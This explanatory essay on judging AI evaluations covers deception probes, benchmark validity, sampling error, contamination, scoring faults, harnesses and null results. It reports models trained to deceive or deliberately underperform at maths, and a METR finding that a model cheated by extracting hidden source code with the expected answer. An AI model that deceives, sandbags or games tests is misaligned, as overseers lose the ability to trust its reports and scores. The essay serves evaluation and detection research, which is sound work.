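Even a perfect belief detector would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

Many researchers train probes directly on deception. They usually give a model the same simple questions under two instructions, one to answer honestly and one to deceive, and fit a linear classifier to the activations. A well-known example is the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), often called the Apollo probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that such probes reach an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but become unreliable when the data change. Kumar attributes much of the problem to narrow training data. In models with 4 billion and 27 billion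 parameters, probes trained on replies in varied styles averaged an AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data.

Even when researchers vary the style, a probe may still be detecting the instruction to deceive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. They conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive, not the content of particular lies. But we'd also expect the instructions to matter a great deal if the probes only detected that the model had been told to deceive. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the probes on models that ignore the instruction and answer honestly, and on models that deceive without being told to. Natarajan and colleagues also report false alarms on honest replies.

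In their experiments, a single probe for all types of deception improved the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108. The larger gain may partly reflect luck, because the probes were chosen after seeing the results, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that it is achievable when the type is known in advance. They recommend deciding which kind of deception matters and building a probe for it.

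A truth probe can also score low when the information about truth is still in the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies probes trained only on prompts where the model complies and answers truthfully. In those prompts, the true answer is always the one the model is about to give, so the probe can learn to track either. If it tracks the model's answer, it will rank truth and falsehood the wrong way round when the model deceives. At the final layer, such probes had an AUROC near zero on deceptive answers, while probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive prompts scored 1.000. The information was present even in a model whose training had led it to answer falsely every time. Nobody has shown that the same confusion explains the probe failures other researchers have reported.

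### Deciding which replies are lies

To measure how often a probe catches lies and how often it raises false alarms, researchers need to know which replies are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why this is difficult. Suppose someone trains a model to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex, without representing it as false. The output is the same in all three cases, so if the probe doesn't flag the sentence, it may have missed a lie or may be correct.

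*Did You Lie* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive. For most families, it found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Those researchers had usually checked for deceptive behaviour, which was enough for their own purposes, but not for the beliefs behind it.

It's easier to establish what a model knows when prompts cause it to lie. Cooney and colleagues collected trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then gave it a reason to lie, such as pressure, a role to play or a direct instruction. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also establishes a belief before classifying a statement as a lie. It uses several related questions and counts an answer as a belief only if the model answers consistently, which larger models do more often. Consistent answers are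 good evidence of knowledge, but a model that consistently conceals something would also pass this check.

### Calibration on models with a known trait

Prompting a model to lie leaves clues in the text that a probe can use. To calibrate a detector without such clues, researchers train a hidden trait into a model, called a model organism, and count how often the detector finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), one team trained a concealed objective into a model and other teams tried to discover it.

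Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some act on the user's gender but deny knowing it. Others deliberately do badly at mathematics or have hidden habits taken from an earlier audit benchmark, AuditBench. All of them mention the hidden trait in their chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answer, but deny it in the answer. Because training had shaped that reasoning too, the researchers also set tasks that required the hidden belief without asking about it. The models with the gender secret showed the intended behaviour on 60% to 78% of new prompts.

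They then compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. Guessing gives 0.50. On prompted lies, the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought had medians between 0.81 and 0.85. The table shows the results when the lying came from training.

| Detector | How it works | Balanced accuracy on trained lying |
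|---|---|---|
| Apollo | A probe trained on honest and deceptive replies | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Examines the model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with the lie | 0.50 |
| Did-You-Lie | A probe on the activations after someone asks the model whether it lied | 0.65 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | Another model reads the reasoning | 0.82 |

Anyone who calibrated the first three on prompted lies would have badly overestimated their performance on trained lies. The judge's good result is weak evidence about how well it would do on models that hide their reasoning, because Cooney and colleagues selected training examples in which the chain of thought revealed the trait.

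To find out why the probes failed, Cooney and colleagues used prompts to make ordinary models keep the same gender secret. The Apollo probe failed on these too, so its problem was at least partly the type of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on the prompted models and failed only on the fine-tuned ones, which Cooney and colleagues take as evidence that fine-tuning itself causes the probe to fail. But only the prompted models had the instruction in their context, so the probe may have been detecting the instruction, much as the sandbagging probe in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* depended on text that described the behaviour.

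Balanced accuracy is also not enough to interpret an individual flag. A detector that catches 65% of lies and flags 35% of honest replies has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, as does one that catches 31% and flags 1%. The first is less than twice as likely to flag a lie as an honest reply, while the second is 31 times as likely. If lies are rare, most flags from either detector could still be wrong.

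An ordinary model can serve as a control. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B whether it had hidden goals or had learned to conceal things, it falsely confessed on 17% to 27% of the questions, depending on the dataset. An open-source replication of the model from the auditing game is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B. If a fine-tuned model confesses to a hidden goal a quarter of the time, researchers should compare that rate with the original model's before treating the confessions as evidence of a hidden goal.

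Error rates from model organisms may not carry over to a model that learned to deceive in some other way. Researchers have to prove that a model organism holds the concealed belief before they can use it, and that proof is itself a form of lie detection. The test set therefore includes only models whose lies some method can detect. It would exclude a model that concealed its beliefs in every setting, so the measured detection rate is probably too high for the models that matter most.

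The number of cases is also small. If a detector caught all 13 model organisms, and they were a random sample of the deceptive models it would be used on, it could still miss up to 21% of such models at the 95% confidence level. But the 13 came from two closely related base models and belong to three families, so they probably share many features that a detector could exploit. If they amounted to three independent cases, the limit would rise to 63%. To learn whether a detector works on unfamiliar kinds of deception, researchers should keep whole families out of its training data and report the results for each family separately.

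Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can support confident claims about whether a model is lying. Even on prompted lies, their best single-layer probe reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest models they tested. They see more promise in using probes to help auditors decide where to look. A probe can be useful for this even if it detects something that only accompanies lying, as long as the auditors then gather other evidence about the replies it flags.

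## Judge a high benchmark score

A benchmark is in one way easier to interpret than a lie detector, because anyone with the answer key can mark a chemistry answer without knowing what the model believes. It is harder to decide what the correct answers show. Suppose a model scores 80% on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer even with Google. Someone could conclude that the model did well on these questions, that it would do well on similar ones, or that it is good at reasoning.

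### From a score to an ability

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates claims about a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which they can't. For example, accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. As in Kane's approach, a broader conclusion from the same score needs more evidence. The table shows how this works for GPQA, based on the evidence in the paper that introduced it.

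| Claim about a model with a high score | Evidence needed | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | The questions cover the subjects fairly (content validity), and the score holds up in other settings (external validity) | A map of the subfields covered, and a comparison with other multiple-choice science tests |
| It can answer graduate-level science questions in general | GPQA scores predict results on an accepted measure, such as real graduate exams (criterion validity) | Correlations with such exams or with later performance |
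| It has a general ability to reason | GPQA measures reasoning, all of its main parts, and nothing else (construct validity) | Correlations with other reasoning tests, and a way to separate reasoning from memorised knowledge |

Construct validity includes convergent validity, which means that scores agree with other measures of the same ability, and discriminant validity, which means that they don't simply follow a different ability. Specialists do much better on GPQA than other people, which Salaudeen and colleagues count in its favour. But the gap mainly shows that the questions require specialised knowledge, and a model that had learned the contents of every chemistry textbook but reasoned badly might also do well.

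Someone might also use GPQA to argue that a model can diagnose patients. The most direct support would be data showing that GPQA scores predict diagnostic accuracy. Without such data, the argument relies on constructs. It assumes that a high score shows scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning overlaps with medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning leads to correct diagnoses. Psychologists use the term "nomological network" for a map of how abilities relate to each other and to tests. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI researchers usually don't have one.

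Many benchmark papers present no evidence of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About 78% defined the ability being tested, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. These percentages are approximate, because agreement on the 46 papers read by two reviewers averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers papers only through 2024.

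### Sampling error

The questions on a benchmark are a small selection from those its designers could have used, and another selection would give a somewhat different score. Each item scores 1 or 0, with a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the model's true accuracy on questions of this kind. Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the score is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

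with the measured score standing in for p. A range of about two standard errors either side of the score gives a 95% confidence interval.

In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 200 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias with three options per question. The model scored 34.0%, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Random guessing would average 33.3%, so this score is no evidence that the model did anything but guess.

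Comparing two models adds the uncertainty of both scores. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model has to fix a real bug in an open-source project. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The standard errors are 1.9 and 1.8 points, so if the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

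√(1.9² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.6 points

The 6-point rise is 2.3 times as large as this, so chance in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain all of it. But the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, so the true improvement could be very small or nearly twice as large as measured.

The results weren't independent, because both models attempted the same 500 problems. This usually makes the estimated difference between their scores more precise. Suppose the newer model solved 50 problems that the older one missed, and missed 20 that the older one solved. The standard error of the difference is then √(50 + 20 − 30²/500)/500, or about 1.7 points, and the interval narrows to between 3 and 9 points. Researchers can do this calculation only if someone publishes both models' results for each problem.

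We know by counting that the newer model solved more of these 500 problems. The uncertainty is about whether it would also do better on similar problems, and the formula understates that uncertainty. The original SWE-bench drew its problems from just 12 Python projects, and a model that understands one Django bug may be better at the next one. Adding more problems from the same projects wouldn't show how well a model works on code from other projects.

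The formula also doesn't show whether the selection of questions is biased. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle numbers that make it harder. At least 27% of the benchmarks in their review relied partly on whatever data was easiest to obtain. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

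### Memorised items

SWE-bench's bugs and fixes are public, and AI companies train models on public code. To test whether models had been trained on the problems, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received each problem's description, official fix and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details that the other model could only have produced from memory. Another model judged the replies and checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models reproduced the fix or specific wording from the description for at least some problems.

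The published examples vary in strength. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini produced both the description and the corrected line of code, which is very unlikely without earlier exposure. Claude quoted several lines of code and a comment word for word, but the official fix deletes those lines. They come from the old version of the file, which a model is given during the test anyway. This shows that Claude had memorised the project's code, but is weaker evidence that it had memorised a solution. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

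OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them had a hidden test that required an "edit_only" parameter, which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Thirty-one problems are 6.2% of the benchmark, about the same as the best score's rise over six months. Exposure on that scale could account for the rise, although OpenAI doesn't show that it did.

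Researchers who find memorised items in a benchmark still don't know how much those items raised the score. To measure this, they need to test the model on new items that match the old ones, and check that the new ones aren't harder. For instance, models may have been less accurate on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test set because they had overfitted to the old photographs, or because the new ones were slightly harder.

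A model that finished training before either set appeared can separate the two explanations. Suppose such a model scores 60% on the old items and 55% on the new ones, while a recent model scores 80% and 60%. The older model can't have memorised either set, so its 5-point drop estimates how much harder the new items are. The recent model dropped 20 points, leaving about 15 points to be explained by memorisation or something else specific to the old items. This assumes the extra difficulty affects both models equally, and all four scores have sampling error.

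### Shortcuts

A model can also do well on items it has never seen by exploiting a pattern in how people wrote them. Li and colleagues found a simple case in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions. The software that loaded one version of the test always listed the correct answers first, and Qwen got a perfect score in an early run. A model with a slight preference for earlier options would benefit from this order whether or not it knew the answers. The researchers therefore switched to a version with one correct answer per question and shuffled the options.

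Researchers alter a benchmark's questions to look for less obvious shortcuts. Some alterations keep the correct answer the same, such as rewording a question or relabelling its options, and the score should barely move. Others change the correct answer, for example by replacing "heaviest" with "lightest", and the model should change its answer to match. A model that passes both checks probably isn't relying on the wording that changed, though it may rely on a pattern that the alterations left in place.

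Researchers can also hide the question and show only the options. If a model still scores 50% on a four-option test, it can work out many of the answers from the options alone, and 50% is a better baseline than the 25% expected from guessing.

### When the check itself fails

Audits of this kind can go wrong without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues audited five safety benchmarks with two small models, using 200 items from each, and recorded their own mistakes. Their program was supposed to relabel the answer options, but the code that built the final prompts never used the new labels, so every TruthfulQA and BBQ question meant to be relabelled reached the models unchanged.

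When researchers alter a benchmark's labels, an unchanged score is evidence against a shortcut only if the alteration reached the model. If a mistake prevented that, the score would also stay the same, which is the result people hope for. To check, researchers can read some of the prompts the model received and include a few alterations that ought to change the score.

Other mistakes were in the scoring. A program that searched Qwen's replies for an answer could interpret only 44% of them on TruthfulQA and marked the rest wrong, so rewording the prompt could change the score just by changing the style of the replies. For ToxiGen, a benchmark on toxic language, the scorer compared the probabilities of two answer words but looked for them only among the 50 most likely tokens. Usually neither word was there, so the scorer defaulted to the more common answer and rewording appeared to have no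 effect. Li and colleagues had introduced this error while fixing an earlier one.

Their early method also miscalculated uncertainty. It resampled the original items and their altered versions separately instead of as pairs, which exaggerates the uncertainty about the difference in scores.

On BBQ, changing the social group in a question should not change a fair model's answer. Qwen's score didn't change, which could mean that the model was fair or that the test wasn't working. Since its accuracy was close to chance, it may also have largely ignored the question. A model that always chose option A, for example, would show no change either.

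Li and colleagues propose six checks for such audits, and none of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six. No combination could have, because Li and colleagues hadn't fully implemented two of the checks. The study covers only two models and one team's code, so it shows that these failures happen but doesn't establish how often.

### Faulty scoring

In 2024, OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500 that seemed sound. It later had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of these problems (59.4%).

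| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | The tests fail unless the code contains a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions |
| The tests check for things the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The description covers one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

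OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, which are more likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, have serious faults. If no model could pass those tests without having seen the official fix, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and a score of 80.9% would be close to that limit. A score above 83.6% would then suggest memorisation, since a model that has memorised the official fix can also reproduce the function name the tests require.

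Faulty scoring can also raise scores. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of the ten benchmarks it examined for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. In one airline-booking test, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. This could happen if, for example, the right outcome was often to leave a booking unchanged. Running an idle agent is an easy way to find this baseline, and a score of 45% would be much less impressive if doing nothing earned 38%.

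A scoring error can reverse the meaning of a result. Each item in CrowS-Pairs is a pair of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. Li and colleagues' early software treated the more stereotypical sentence as the correct choice, so Mistral 7B's score of 99% looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model had almost always chosen the stereotype.

### Cheating

Even with a sound answer key, researchers have to decide what to do when a model gets the right result by cheating. METR, which evaluates AI models, gives them software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave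 the expected answer.

| How METR counted attempts to cheat | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That is reasonable for estimating what the model will accomplish within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The estimate could also be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated can skew the result, because the model didn't cheat on a random selection of tasks, and several of the most informative long ones dropped out. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model satisfied the scoring program, which someone worried about the security of tests might want to know.

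METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It also believes that the wording of instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so a different prompt might have changed all three. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

### The harness

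ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports a score of 62.7% or 99.9% for the model, depending on the harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to make them fit.

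| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that the model couldn't work out the other games. It seems to have lost track of its earlier work when it had to rely on notes.

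ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is therefore misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely shared comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

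In tests of AI agents, the harness may also include a simulated customer played by another language model. Caban cites experiments in which changing that model altered the agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. If two agents were tested with different simulated customers, a small difference in their scores could come entirely from the customers.

The adapter result does rule out the explanation that Astra finished these games by brute force. Trying moves until something worked would take a great many moves, and at maximum effort Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

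### Measuring the wrong ability

If a benchmark meant to test reasoning actually measures knowledge, neither new items nor a better harness will expose the problem. One way to check discriminant validity is Coston's falsification test, which compares how well an algorithm predicts the intended outcome and an unwanted one. In the admissions example, the algorithm used students' test scores and earlier grades to predict whether their first-year law school grades would be above the median. Coston reports an AUROC of only 0.63 for those grades, compared with 0.89 for whether the student was white and 0.50 for gender.

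The algorithm failed the test for race because, of the four outcomes compared, race had the smallest error for 91% of the applicants. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because 93% of people in these data were white, so giving everyone a 93% chance of being white would also produce a small error nearly every time. The same approach would do worse on a median split, where each group has about half the people. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common each group is, so it is better evidence that the algorithm had picked up on race.

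Coston also tested COMPAS, a score meant to predict which defendants will reoffend. Its AUROC was 0.70 for predicting rearrest within two years, 0.69 for predicting whether a defendant was under 25, and 0.68 for predicting whether a defendant was Black. The test did not establish that COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts youth or race. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the significance threshold of 0.025.

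Researchers could run an equivalent check on a reasoning benchmark by testing whether models' scores predict their results on other reasoning tasks better than they predict their results on recall tests. Coston designed the procedure for yes-or-no predictions about individuals, so researchers would have to adapt it, and they should choose outcomes that are about equally hard to guess. They may not find a difference, because models that reason better often also know more. If they don't, a high score wouldn't show whether the benchmark measures reasoning or recall.

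### The case for benchmarks

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a benchmark can be useful even if it doesn't measure the ability in its title. A GPQA score still shows how often a model chooses the right answer to questions of a stated kind. It may also be useful for prediction, even if no one has settled what ability it measures. If scores on Olympiad mathematics reliably predicted accuracy on university linear algebra, people could use them to make that prediction while still disagreeing about what mathematical reasoning is.

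A benchmark can also rank models correctly even if its scores are wrong. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, scores fell but the models stayed in largely the same order, with several changing places. Suppose model A can solve 80% of programming problems and model B 75%, but faulty tests reject every solution to a tenth of the problems. Their scores fall to 72% and 67.5%, and A is still ahead.

This works because the fault affects both models equally. If B had also memorised the solutions to 30% of the sound problems, its score would rise to about 74% and it would overtake A. Companies train their models on different data, so one model can easily have seen more of a benchmark than another. A common harness removes one source of unequal treatment, but it can't correct for this difference in exposure. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after concluding that improvements increasingly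 reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

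## Judge a low score or a failure to find something

If a probe can't find a concept in a model's activations, or a model does badly on a chemistry test, that is some evidence that the model lacks the concept or can't do chemistry. The common warning that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong if taken literally. Econlib quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the probability of a hypothesis before a test is a weighted average of its probabilities after each possible result, so if finding something would raise the probability, not finding it must lower it. How far it falls depends on how likely the test was to find the thing if it was there.

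### Statistical power

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. If α is the test's false-positive rate, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is

P(nothing found | absent) / P(nothing found | present) = (1 − α) / (1 − power)

Suppose α is 5% and a researcher starts with even odds that the effect exists. If the test has 90% power, finding nothing is 9.5 times as likely when the effect is absent as when it is present, so the probability of the effect falls to about 10%. With 20% power, finding nothing is only 1.2 times as likely when the effect is absent, and the probability falls to 46%.

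For example, a probe might be right about 60% of the time on new statements, where guessing would be right half the time. On a test set of 50 statements, it would need 32 correct answers to reach significance at the 5% level, which it would manage only about a third of the time. With 200 statements, it would reach significance 86% of the time. A probe that was right 80% of the time would almost always reach significance with just 50 statements. A claim about a test's power therefore has to include the size of the effect.

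Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, reports that about half of scientific papers wrongly present a non-significant result as showing no effect. He recommends deciding beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter, then checking whether the data rule out anything larger. In his example, researchers comparing the heart rates of red deer when walking and when rutting decide that a difference of less than 10 beats per minute is unimportant. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of 0.245, which many people would report as "no difference". But the researchers can claim no meaningful difference only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and 10. If it extends past −10, they need more data.

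The same method works for an ablation. A researcher could decide in advance that a change of less than 5 percentage points in a model's refusal rate is unimportant. An interval from −1 to 3 points would then support the claim that the ablated component makes no important difference to refusals under these conditions. An interval from −4 to 12 points would not support it, although neither result is statistically significant.

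### No failures in 300 attempts

Many safety tests look for failures and find none. Suppose a company sends a model 300 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate is π and the requests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − π)³⁰⁰. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive an upper limit for such cases by finding the rate at which n trials would all be free of failures just 5% of the time:

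(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The exact limit for 300 requests is 0.99%. The exact formula also gave the limits of 21% and 63% for a detector that had caught all 13 or all three of the model organisms it was tested on.

The company can therefore exclude a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't exclude lower rates. A model that failed on one request in 1,000 would still have a 74% chance of refusing all 300, and with a million such requests a day, it would fail about 1,000 times daily. To exclude a rate above one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 requests without a failure.

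Small samples exclude very little. Carter and Woolson consider treatments meant to prevent the hearing loss that a cancer drug causes in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients try a treatment and none loses any hearing, the result excludes only rates above 28% at the 90% confidence level. This rules out a rate of 31%, but the treatment might still barely help.

The formula assumes that someone would notice every failure. If the company's graders catch only half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles to about 2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says that when a trial reports no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

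It also assumes the trials are independent. If the 300 requests are 10 requests, each worded 30 ways, and the model always treats rewordings alike, the company has only 10 independent trials and the limit is 26%.

Most importantly, the limit on the failure rate applies only to requests like those the company tested. If employees wrote them all in English, the limit doesn't cover requests in Welsh, or users who keep trying new wordings until one works.

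### When a linear probe fails

If a linear probe fails a test with enough statistical power, the information can't be decoded linearly at the layer and position tested, for inputs like those in the test. It may still be there in another form. Suppose one coordinate of an activation, a, is 1 if a statement would be true without the word "not" and −1 if it would be false. Another coordinate, b, is 1 if the statement doesn't contain "not" and −1 if it does. The full statement is true when a × b = 1. If all four combinations are equally common, a logistic regression probe on a and b will do no better than guessing, because neither coordinate predicts truth by itself and adding them doesn't help. A probe that can multiply them will be right every time.

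The failed linear probe does not show that the model lacks information about truth. Nor does the successful probe show that the model represents truth, since the probe could be doing a multiplication that the model never does. The same problem arose with a network trained on the board game Othello, when a linear probe for the state of the board did badly.

The researcher may also have probed the wrong layer or token position. A model might represent a concept with a few linear features at one layer but not at the layer probed, according to a comment on the forum post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*. Probing all layers and several token positions makes a null result more informative, though each probe still needs enough data to succeed.

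Poor data can also lower a score. In Garg's meta-analysis experiment, probe scores fell on noisier studies mainly because those studies contained less information, so the drop wasn't evidence of a worse representation.

### When an SAE has no feature for a concept

A missing SAE feature is even weaker evidence, because an SAE has a limited number of features and may not have one for the concept a researcher cares about. Lin and Liu's list of unstated assumptions includes feature completeness, the assumption that an SAE captures every feature with a causal role.

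Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested completeness by comparing SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They matched each feature in a larger SAE to the feature in a smaller one with the most similar direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as new if its best match scored below 0.7.

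Bussmann and Leask's earlier post on the work, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, reports that about a third of the larger SAE's features were new by this standard. The share was higher for the two smallest SAEs, where 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger one (43%) had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. Bussmann and Leask describe the threshold of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary, so these percentages are approximate. They also individually added each of the larger SAE's features to the smaller SAE. This made the smaller SAE reconstruct activations more accurately for 628 of the 657 new features but only 281 of the other 879, so most of the new features did contain information that the smaller SAE had missed.

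One feature in the larger SAE was active on the phrase "make sure". The closest feature in the smaller SAE was for words like "suggest" and "note", and its similarity was only 0.35. Someone who searched the smaller SAE for a "make sure" feature and found none would have been wrong to conclude that GPT-2 Small has no such feature in the layer studied.

Training another SAE of the same size wouldn't have revealed much of what was missing. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of the features in one had a close match in the other, so agreement between two SAEs is poor evidence that either is complete.

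A larger SAE can also lack a feature that a smaller one has. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A large one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle", because the training penalty favours activating one feature instead of two. The large SAE then has no feature for "blue", although the network represents it. Leask and colleagues found such combinations in practice, including a feature for Einstein that they could break down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

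Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used SAEs to detect harmful intent in requests that included jailbreaks, and tested them on jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The SAE results were disappointing, but linear probes on the full activations were almost perfect. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAE features were a poor way to extract it.

### Planting a known signal

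A positive control shows whether a method would have detected something by testing it on a case where that thing is known to be present. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made one for SAEs by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, each also with 3,200 features, and counted how many of the known features each SAE recovered.

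In the easier version, every feature was equally common. One type of SAE, called TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. The other three types recovered almost none, and one found only three of the 3,200. In the more realistic version, the most common features were active about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, and nearly all of those were common ones.

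All four types of SAE had similar reconstruction scores in the second version, explaining about 71% of the variance, even though three of them had missed more than nine-tenths of the features. Korznikov and colleagues also found that, on a real model, SAEs with some parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 on a common measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A good score on such measures therefore doesn't show that an SAE would have found a particular concept.

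If an SAE recovers 8% of the features that exist, failing to find a feature is only about 1.09 times (1/0.92) as likely when the feature is absent as when it exists. For TopK, the ratio would be about 1.75. These figures are only illustrative, because the artificial features had random directions and occurred independently, and real features don't. But a concept such as deception is probably rare in ordinary text, and the SAEs missed the rare features.

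Positive controls for probes are easier. A researcher can add a weak signal along a random direction to half of the activations and test whether the probe can tell the halves apart. She can then weaken the signal until the probe fails, to find the smallest signal it detects. The control has to be about as difficult to detect as the real target. A probe that can detect the word "not" in a sentence may still be unable to detect sarcasm.

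### Low scores on capability tests

A model may do badly on a test because the testers didn't elicit what it can do. Elicitation includes the choice of prompt, tools, extra training and computing budget. Faulty scoring can also lower a score, as when some SWE-bench tests rejected correct solutions.

Elicitation can change a score greatly. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 35.2% to 99.9%, depending on the harness and the reasoning effort. Anyone who saw only the lowest score would have badly underestimated the model. The gains on other benchmarks could be much smaller, since ARC-AGI-3's games require a player to remember a long series of moves.

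Allowing more attempts is another way to use more computing power. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts. Whether this counts as being able to solve the problem depends on how the model is used. A programmer can run tests on all 64 programs and keep one that works, but a patient given 64 different diagnoses has no similar way to tell which is right.

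Prompting can raise a score without drawing out more ability. If the scoring software can't parse many of a model's replies, as happened when Li and colleagues tested Qwen, telling the model to answer with a single letter might raise its score even if its answers stay the same.

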